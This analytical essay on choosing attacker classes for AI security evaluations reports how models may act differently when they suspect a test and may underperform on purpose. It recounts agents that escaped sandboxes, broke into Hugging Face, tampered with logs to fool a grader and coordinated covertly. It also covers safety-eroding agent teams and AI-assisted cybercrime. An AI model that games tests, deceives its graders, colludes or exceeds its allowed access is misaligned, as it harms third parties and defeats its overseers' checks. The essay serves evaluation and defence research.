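Underestimating a model's ability matters more for plans that require more successful steps. At an 18% success rate per step, a plan with three independent hidden steps works about 0.6% of the time. If better elicitation would have raised the rate to 50%, the three-step plan would work 12.5% of the time, about 21 times as often, while a one-step plan would work only about 2.8 times as often.

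Anthropic acknowledged that it had tried different prompts but had not trained the model for the test, so the model might have done better under other conditions. Another test was meant to show whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, but elicitation was so poor that Anthropic had no confidence in the results. Tests can also overestimate a model's ability. Anthropic told METR privately that the side-task experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower.

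Evaluators have trouble using tests to set any upper limit on what newer models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper bound on its abilities from these tasks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's own best task-based tests of AI research ability have also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

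If a model passes every test, the results establish only a minimum for its ability. Evaluators who want to give the attacker the model's measured ability must then estimate how far above that minimum to set it.

One way to set the attacker's abilities is to have a skilled person play the model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was a hostile Claude. This method can overestimate the model's abilities, because a person may plan better than the model, but it can also underestimate them, because a person cannot work as fast or run hundreds of copies of himself.

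METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed separately whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust, and it expected this to change substantially within months. Assessing these separately makes the red-teamer's exercise easier to interpret, because a person who succeeds has shown that the opportunity exists, but not that the model has the means to take it.

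### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic called the model's suspicion that it was being tested the biggest challenge in its assessment of Opus 4.6. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Suspicion has since become more common. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether it privately treated a scenario as a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the suspicion was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

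| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a serious gap, because the 43% figure could mean very different things. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and that suspicion prevented all misbehaviour in 43% of them. If those transcripts were otherwise like the rest, the model would have misbehaved in 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%, without suspicion. That is a modest correction. However, if the model was mostly suspicious in the most tempting scenarios, the true figure could be many times higher. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse than usual. METR was less worried by Opus 4.6's deceptive behaviour in a simulated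 business because the model sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game.

A small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gives some idea of the possible effect. It tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

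An evaluator who used only the version with the extra line would conclude that Fable 5.1 cheated more than seven times as often as Fable 5.2. Without the line, Fable 5.1 cheated less than twice as often. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, covers one sentence in one task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But it shows how a model could seem to improve greatly from one version to the next partly because the newer version is better at recognising tests.

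Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by telling the model to attack, instead of waiting to see whether it would. The model's suspicion then has less effect on what it chooses to do, but could still affect how hard it tries. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming, but such behaviour can be hard to spot. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic gave its automated auditor ten models with hidden quirks, and the auditor identified seven. One of the three it missed was passively holding back on research, which is easy to mistake for ordinary weakness.

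### Agents that overstep to finish a task

Evaluators may need to consider AI attackers other than a hostile and competent model. In several incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026, agents broke into systems while apparently trying to do the work OpenAI had given them.

On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the model was working on a health research task and reached both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, but did not notify the responsible Australian agency until 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response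 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company later flagged two more incidents as critical, and that it had also taken months to discover or disclose them.

In the best-documented case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to agents looking for ways to cheat on the test and persisting with tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Training had also rewarded some agents for probing the limits of their environment.

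Most of the agents already had answers that would have counted, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores. They kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answers.

Some of these agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, so "careless" does not quite describe them all. One paused, then went ahead after another agent told it to, although that agent had no authority to give permission. Others refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents also tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. An agent can therefore deceive people even if it has no plan beyond getting a good score.

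The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The criticism has some merit, since a defender may not care whether an agent tampers with logs to gain power or to get a high score. Still, the published evidence fits agents overreaching on a task better than agents following a long-term hostile plan.

The incident also shows how a test of one agent can underestimate the attacker. Greenblatt counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, although OpenAI had put them in separate environments. OpenAI says that sharing discoveries this way let them achieve far more than any single agent might have. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), one model also used material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. An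 evaluator who gives a single agent a clean environment would miss both advantages. The agents that drove the incident also used unusually large amounts of reasoning, so a test that allowed little computing might not have shown what they could do.

Anthropic had partly anticipated this kind of agent in its February report. The report's threat model included "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, and Anthropic's testers had seen Opus 4.6 send unauthorised emails and aggressively acquire login tokens. But most of the analysis concerned hidden goals, and Anthropic thought such overeagerness was unlikely to contribute to any of the routes to catastrophe it had listed. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. This is evidence against Anthropic's judgement, though not conclusive, because OpenAI was testing different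 models with reduced safeguards. Later in 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Like other collections of failures, this one does not measure how often such behaviour happens.

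### Teams that behave worse than one agent

A group of agents can also cause harm even when no agent oversteps. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

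The task set two goals that the agents could not both meet, so they had to choose between safety and cost. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

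Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on the other task.

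Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

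This is good evidence but not proof, because the researchers did not randomly assign testing or repairs to runs. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The study also covered only Claude models.

The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the project manager write a safety specification. Group chats and peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

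Such a team behaves less like an attacker than like the guards at Y-12, who heard hammering and assumed it was somebody else's business. Its failure is closer to the mistakes that Shah and colleagues separate from misuse and misalignment, so evaluators who look only for hostile models would probably never run this test.

### Can defences against a hostile model stop a careless one?

Defenders of the usual approach can reply that a separate class is unnecessary, because a barrier that stops a model trying to get through should also stop one that reaches it by accident. Similarly, a monitor that flags break-ins can do so regardless of the agent's motive.

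OpenAI's incident partly supports this reply, because the defences seem to have been suitable for the agents. The company estimates that its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the model with its public product's instructions and software could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times less likely. These estimates may be optimistic, because OpenAI made them after learning what to look for.

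They were not running on the tests where the incident happened. A developer that fears a scheming model might concentrate its defences where such a model would gain most, such as near the weights. But an agent that is only trying to finish its task can cause trouble wherever the task is difficult and a shortcut is available.

A defence built for a schemer can also be too slow for a careless agent. If a hostile plan needs many hidden steps over several weeks, catching any one of them may be enough to stop it. A careless agent may delete a database in one step, and reading the monitor's alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent that.

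In the sepsis task, there may be no suspicious step to catch. Each programming agent can complete its part as instructed, and the finished program can still send home patients who then die. A monitor that checks each agent's work separately for sabotage could approve all eight parts.

Careless actions may also be much more common than hostile ones. Suppose that in a million runs, agents take 1,000 dangerous actions through carelessness and one out of hostility, and the defences stop 99% of each. On average, 10 careless actions would get through, but only 0.01 hostile ones. A developer might reasonably accept a 1% failure rate for the hostile model and still have ten accidents from carelessness.

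A remedy for careless agents may not work against hostile ones. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams ran on the same model as the other agents, so if that model were hostile, the safety lead might be too.

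## How AI assistance changes what low-skilled attackers can do

In OpenAI's incidents, AI agents broke into systems without being told to. Criminals also use AI models deliberately, which can make a description of an attacker class outdated. RAND's lowest level, OC1, is a single person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. An evaluator who tests against this person also assumes that someone with those resources can do only what they could in 2024, when RAND wrote the definition. If a model can now write a program that this person couldn't, the person still fits the definition, but the test may be far too easy.

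AI relaxes some of an attacker's limits more than others. It can write code, translate messages and repeat a dull task thousands of times, but it can't make someone willing to risk prison, and it doesn't by itself give anyone a staff pass. AI may also help more in a cyberattack than it did in the laboratory trial with novices, because a model can often carry out a step on a computer instead of just explaining it.

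### Three kinds of uplift

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a chart by a company that works on AI security, separates three ways in which a model could help an attacker. The attacker may be able to do something that used to be too difficult (an expertise upgrade), or do the same thing to many more targets (a scale upgrade). A model can also help someone build a tool that other people then use. The chart gives an example for each type of attacker, paraphrased here:

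| Attacker | Expertise upgrade | Scale upgrade | Tools for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical person | Causing harm once inside a system | Learning that a cyberattack is an option | Access to today's best capabilities |
| Technical non-expert | Running a whole attack | Learning that a cyberattack is an option | Automated attack tool |
| Niche expert, such as a crime group | Attacking hardened targets | Committing more crime, such as targeted phishing | Automated attack tool |
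| Cybersecurity expert | Running an advanced, lasting campaign | Finding and prioritising targets | Automated attack tool |
| State | Genuinely new kinds of attack | Massively expanding its operations | Automated attack tool |
| AI model acting by itself | Improving itself | Copying itself | None listed |

Developers' capability thresholds for cyberattacks mostly concern AI giving more expertise to people with little skill. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still an open question how to treat uplift that is small for each novice but large enough across a population of novices to give attackers the advantage over defenders.

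The chart barely covers low-skilled attackers who use AI to attack on a larger scale. For the two least skilled groups, it lists only the risk that a model gives them the idea of a cyberattack. That may have been reasonable in 2024, but a case from early 2026 suggests it is now out of date.

### Cases from 2025 and early 2026

Two companies have published fairly detailed accounts of attackers who relied on AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from August of that year, describes people who misused its Claude models. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a thief whom Amazon's security team discovered. (FortiGate is a brand of firewall, a device that controls traffic into a network.)

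| Attacker | Scale | Outcome | Main uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist using Claude | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month | Stole data and demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 | Scale |
| Ransomware seller in the UK | Adverts on several criminal forums | Offered AI-built kits for $400 to $1,200 | Expertise, tools for others |
| North Korean remote workers | A large number of accounts | Got and kept engineering jobs under false identities | Expertise |
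| Russian-speaking thief or small group | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, from 11 January to 18 February 2026 | Stole passwords and got deep into several organisations' networks | Scale, some expertise |

The extortion case is weak evidence about what novices can do with AI, since Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated and the attacker gave Claude written instructions about preferred methods. It is better evidence that AI replaces labour, because Claude did much of the work inside victims' networks, analysed the stolen financial data and suggested how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team.

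Anthropic also concluded from this case that old assumptions about how an attacker's skill relates to an attack's complexity no longer hold. The case of the seller of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) supports this claim better. The seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude, but advertised working malware. Anyone who bought a kit would benefit without using an AI model, and banning the seller's account would not take back the kits already sold. Anthropic doesn't say how many people bought one, and criminals could buy ransomware long before this, so it is hard to tell how much the buyers gained.

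North Korea's remote workers used to need years of training at elite universities, so training capacity limited how many the government could send out. Anthropic found workers who apparently couldn't write basic code or professional English without Claude, but who were passing interviews and keeping their jobs. About 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already being employed.

This is a reason to revisit RAND's 2024 scores, which gave attackers up to OC3 at most a 20% chance of getting an agent hired. RAND didn't include that attack among the seven it expected to change quickly. TheScores might still be right, because the North Korean workers belong to a state programme and mostly want salaries, whereas an amateur would have to arrange a false identity alone and then reach the model weights. But technical skill is now a much smaller obstacle to getting the job.

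### One thief and 600 firewalls

Amazon's case is the best evidence on what AI does and doesn't do for a low-skilled attacker. AWS rates the attacker's technical ability as low to medium. The attacker got into firewalls that their owners had left reachable from the internet with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, and didn't exploit any flaws in the firewalls' software. AI planned the attacks and wrote so many programs that AWS would normally have expected a well-resourced development team to be behind them.

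However, the thief largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the thief couldn't adapt when the situation differed from the plan or work out why an attempt had failed. In their notes, the thief described one victim's key systems as well protected. When a target was too hard, the thief moved on to an easier one.

No single RAND level describes this attacker well. One person or a very small group working for five and a half weeks seems to fit OC2, or even OC1 given the limited skill. The quantity of software seems closer to the work of the ten professionals in OC3, but the thief couldn't respond as they would when an attack went wrong. AI greatly increased the amount of work the thief could do, but improved the thief's ability to solve unfamiliar problems much less.

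Sophos, which sells security software, found another attacker who used AI in place of staff. Its *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026, around a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network were writing malware and testing it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 components, and their operator later deployed ransomware. Sophos says the methods weren't new.

The 600 firewalls belonged to fewer than 600 victims, because some organisations owned several. Amazon could see so much only because the thief had left plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, so an equally skilled but more careful novice might never have appeared in a report.

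### Why scale matters even when skill doesn't improve

An attacker who gives up whenever a target is well defended can still have many victims by trying enough targets. The expected number of victims is the number of targets tried multiplied by the share the attacker gets into. A skilled criminal working by hand might try 20 companies in a month and get into 30% of them, for a total of 6 victims. A novice with AI might try 20,000 and get into only 1%, for a total of 200. If an evaluator tested both against one well-defended company, the expert would sometimes succeed and the novice almost never would, so the novice would seem harmless.

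Cheaper attacks also change which targets are worth attacking. If an attack on a small company has a 1% chance of earning $5,000 and costs $200 in labour, the attacker loses $150 on average. If AI cuts the cost to $5, the attacker gains $45 on average. An analyst who had removed this attack from an attack tree as unprofitable would have to put it back, even though the company's defences and the chance of success haven't changed.

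### The rise in autumn 2026

British officials changed their account of AI-assisted attacks within a few weeks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts still had not seen a matching increase in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC's blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a "marked rise" since September, so the rise had apparently been under way for weeks before officials could describe it.

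The NCSC's post is mainly about the third column of Irregular's chart, tools that one person builds and others use. Attackers had combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software designed for red teams that directs AI agents through an attack. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a person gave an agent the target and very basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

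On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not identify the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). That week, a second US agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

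News stories differ over how much people still do in these attacks. *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes them as having no human in the loop, but also quotes the FBI's more cautious phrase, "largely automated". ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents. If so, evaluators still need to describe the human attacker, though that person's technical skill is now a weaker guide to what the attack can do.

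According to ThreatRoundup, the open-source testing tool at the centre of the FBI's warning came out in July, attackers were misusing it by August, and it disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and red teams, so this isn't a count of attackers. But removing the original did not stop the tool from spreading, so evaluators can't assume that attackers lose a tool when its developer withdraws it.

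### What Japan's figures can show

The sharpest published increase comes from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a government commission. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give these numbers of reports:

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
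| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's. But the figures cover reports of every kind of unauthorised access and don't separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Nippon.com says only that people think many of the attacks involved AI.

The number of reports can also rise faster than the number of attacks, because every company that kept data with a breached cloud provider may file its own report. Forty such attacks that each affected ten companies would account for 400 of the 830 reports. Nippon.com's December follow-up, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that this problem is growing. Companies also have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, however old it is, so some of October's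 reports may concern earlier attacks that companies found only once they started looking. But the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the full number is probably higher.

News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreigners who couldn't read or write Japanese, and that AI has removed this barrier. AI certainly makes language less of a limit, but models could translate Japanese well long before October 2026, so this can't explain the sudden jump by itself. The spread of automated attack tools fits the timing better, though similar timing is weak evidence of a cause.

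### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The NCSC's findings are less alarming than the number of attacks might suggest. Its staff wrote that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they also said the AI tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get, but still contributed to "an uplift in capability".

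A typical attacker could already carry out each step of an attack, but AI tools work faster, search more thoroughly, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years and which attackers can now find in minutes. Companies with such weaknesses had been relying, probably without knowing it, on attackers being too busy to look, and they have much more to fear from these attackers than companies that had fixed theirs.

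The agency's reassurance has limits, though. Its staff say the current tools are "noisy", meaning they produce a lot of activity that defenders can spot, and that this may change if future tools are built for stealth. The agency may already have missed some quiet attacks. And although it says these attacks "can be prevented", many organisations have tolerated the weaknesses behind them for years.

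The finding that nothing was new may not hold for long either. CrowdStrike's analyst said that attackers were getting good results from older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. On 1 December, a week after its first post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Attackers with cheap models can't necessarily do the same yet, but evaluators shouldn't assume that low-skilled attackers will always be limited to known weaknesses.

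Attacker classes can also become less dangerous. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but clears the brush that would feed later fires. If organisations fix the weaknesses that AI finds, an amateur with today's tools may be able to achieve less two years from now than today.

### What developers and victims can't see

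An AI developer sees only the misuse of its own models. The firewall thief used models from at least two companies, so each company could have seen only part of the operation. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, its developer usually sees nothing. Anthropic thinks its cases probably reflect how attackers use all the leading models. This is plausible, but Anthropic can't check it from its own records.

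A developer may learn little from successfully banning an attacker. Anthropic's report says that in October 2024 its automated systems banned two accounts belonging to a North Korean hacking group before the group had sent a prompt, and the group abandoned its other two accounts. Anthropic would have no record of the group using Claude for harm, but outside researchers say the group has compromised more than 140 victims since the bans.

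It can be hard for victims to tell whether an attacker used AI. The firewall thief relied largely on standard software that legitimate security testers also use, so a victim who finds it on a network learns little about who used it or what help they had. Counts of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably leave out some real cases and include some that had little to do with AI.

### Putting a date on an attacker class

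Evaluators can address much of this by adding a date and a set of tools to the definition of each attacker class. "One person with limited skill, several days and $1,000" could become "one person with limited skill, several days, $1,000, and any AI model or attack software that this money could buy on 1 December 2026". The red team would then get the same tools, including open models without safeguards and programs built by others. The cost of the tools would come out of the attacker's budget, like the price of the passwords that Lapsus$ bought.

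The Frontier Model Forum recommends regularly updating threat models with information about how attackers use AI in practice. The open-source testing tool suggests that a yearly review is too slow. Attackers were misusing it within weeks of its release, but the FBI's first alert came on 13 November, about three months after the misuse began. A developer that waited for an official warning would have spent those months testing against outdated assumptions about attackers. It would be safer to recheck the attacker class whenever an important model or tool appears, and to give every result an expiry date. Some threat forecasts already have one, such as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which covers the period to 2028.

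The three kinds of uplift also need different tests. An ordinary uplift trial with novices can measure an expertise upgrade. For scale, evaluators could give a tester a large set of simulated companies, with the same mixture of good and bad defences as real ones, and count how many fall per day or per dollar. Most existing thresholds would miss this effect. One of Meta's, for instance, asks whether a model can break into a company that follows best practice, which is exactly the kind of target the firewall thief gave up on. (Meta has a separate threshold for fraud on a large scale.)

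To test whether a model helps create tools that others could use, evaluators could have an expert build a tool with the model's help and then give it to novices, much as they could with a jailbreak that others copy. A trial in which novices only talk to the model would miss this risk, because the people who bought ransomware from the British seller didn't need to talk to a model.

Evaluators should change a novice attacker's limits one at a time, which would be more accurate than moving every novice up a level or two. For example, they could give a single low-skilled tester as many AI agents as the budget allows, and leave the tester's inside access and willingness to get caught unchanged. A red team of ten professionals would match the firewall thief's output but would also solve problems that defeated the thief, so a defence that was good enough against the thief might fail the test.

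## Choosing between worst-case and realistic attackers

Even with up-to-date attacker classes, an evaluator must choose which to test, because nobody has the resources to test them all. Some security specialists plan for the strongest attacker they can imagine, while others plan for observed attackers and the attacks they would find worthwhile.

### The argument for the worst case

In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research describes and then criticises the traditional worst-case model. In that model, one attacker tries a list of attacks on one defender until one works or the list runs out. The defender has to block every attack, because a single gap lets the attacker in.

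The worst-case model allows for attackers who adapt. If a defender blocks only last year's attacks, attackers may simply switch to others, as happened with most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Evaluators who use this model also don't have to guess how likely an attack is. Control evaluations similarly assume that the AI is hostile instead of estimating how likely that is.

Planning for the worst case can also save work, since a defence that stops the strongest attacker should stop the rest. Suppose a company hires former intelligence officers to attack its AI assistant through ordinary customer accounts, and they fail. A teenage hobbyist would probably fail too, provided the officers also tried the jailbreaks that hobbyists copy from each other. But the company would still know little about whether a support contractor who can read the assistant's internal logs could succeed,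 because the officers did not have that access.

The inference also requires the defence to stop the strong attacker almost every time. If the officers succeed in 1% of attempts, each hobbyist may have at most a 1% chance per attempt. But if hobbyists make 300 independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%.

### The argument for realism

Defenders have limited money and time, and the worst-case model doesn't help them decide which defenses to leave out. Under that model, one gap is as bad as a hundred, so a defender who blocks 99 attacks out of 100 has gained nothing.

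Herley also argues that the model can't apply to everyone. If two million attackers target two billion internet users, there are 1,000 users for every attacker, so most users can't face someone who will patiently try everything. In practice, most people ignore most security advice and still avoid regular harm.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by noting that attacks on large numbers of people must be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

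An attacker who can't afford to attack everyone also has to find the people who are worth attacking. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must look for signs that are about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else, since (1/20) / (1/10,000) = 500. Such signs are hard to find, so most profitable victims are never attacked.

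AI weakens this argument by making each attack cheaper. If it cuts the cost a hundredfold, the attacker needs only 1 attack in 2,000 to pay off, and signs that are 5 times as common are good enough. Attacks that were unrealistic when Herley wrote may therefore have become realistic.

The argument is also limited to attackers who want money, as Herley acknowledges. A terrorist group doesn't need to make a profit, and a state may not either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face kept attacking even when further attacks could no longer raise their scores, so reasoning about effort and reward would have predicted their behavior poorly. Herley also accepts that the worst-case model would apply even to thieves if attacks cost nothing or the prize were infinitely valuable.

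### Why it is hard to show that a protection is unnecessary

Suppose a security team warns a developer that a state will steal its model's weights unless two people approve every copy. The developer ignores the advice, and nothing happens for five years. The team can still say that the theft hasn't happened yet.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a claim that a protection is necessary for security can't be falsified. Refuting it would require finding a secure system that lacks the protection. But people can only observe that a system has failed or that it hasn't failed so far, and neither shows that it is secure.

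As a result, defenders can always find reasons to add protections but rarely find evidence to justify removing one. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one. Taken together, such advice can also be impossible to follow. A user with 100 accounts and a separate random password for each might have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

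Comparing people who use a protection with people who don't may not show whether it helps, either. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see a difference.

Defenders can make a claim testable by stating under what conditions, and by when, the protection should make a difference. Herley criticises the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated enough. The security team could instead claim that ten professionals with $1 million and no inside access would copy the weights within three months if one person could approve a copy alone. A red team could try this, and if it failed, the claim would be wrong for at least that team.

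Herley doesn't conclude that untested protections are useless. A developer could reasonably keep some of them when the possible harm is catastrophic, because waiting for evidence from real attacks would be reckless. But each one has a downside. For example, a stricter filter may turn away biologists with legitimate questions, and a developer that keeps adding filters and can never remove one will turn away more of them every year.

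### Basing attackers on evidence

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to base their attackers on evidence. They recommend profiling attackers using threat intelligence and records of system activity, and updating the profiles frequently. Red teams would then focus on the weaknesses with the highest combination of likelihood and harm. Computer security teams also deal with easy weaknesses before complex ones, because attackers tend to look for those first.

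This is sensible advice for a team with a limited budget, but a team that follows it can miss new kinds of attacker. In the same 2025 paper, Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned AI systems seemed to pose very little risk at the time, or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios, but that the concern might grow. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July 2026. An evaluator who had ranked attackers purely by past evidence would probably have put OpenAI's agents near the bottom. This suggests that red teams should reserve part of their budget for the speculative threat models that Sinha and colleagues also accept.

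### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Both approaches can go wrong if evaluators consider only how strong each attacker is and not how many there are. The formula for repeated tries against a safeguard also works for a crowd of attackers. If they make n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If weak attackers make 500 attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a strong attacker makes two attempts at 30% each, that chance is 51%. The strong attacker is 150 times as likely to succeed on any one attempt, but the weak attackers together are more likely to get in. They would need 357 attempts to match the strong attacker's two.

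But the chance of a break-in says nothing about how much damage it does. To include this, an evaluator can estimate the expected harm from each attacker class and add up the results:

H = Σ n · p · D

Here n is the number of attempts a class makes in a year, p is its chance of success per attempt, and D is the average harm from a success. Clymer and colleagues' calculation for novices would provide one term of this sum. These made-up figures add two more classes:

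| Attacker class | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 500 | 0.2% | $2 million | $2 million |
| Skilled outsiders | 2 | 30% | $10 million | $6 million |
| Insiders | 0.1 (one every ten years) | 80% | $50 million | $4 million |
| Total | | | | $12 million |

Novices cause about 60% of the successful attacks but only a sixth of the harm. A developer that counted successful attacks instead of measuring harm would pay too much attention to novices.

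Now suppose the developer will release the system only if the expected harm is below $10 million a year. Its evaluators test novices and skilled outsiders, get a total of $8 million, and approve the release. Leaving out insiders has the same effect as assuming they would cause no harm. With insiders included, the true total is $12 million, so the evaluators should have rejected the system.

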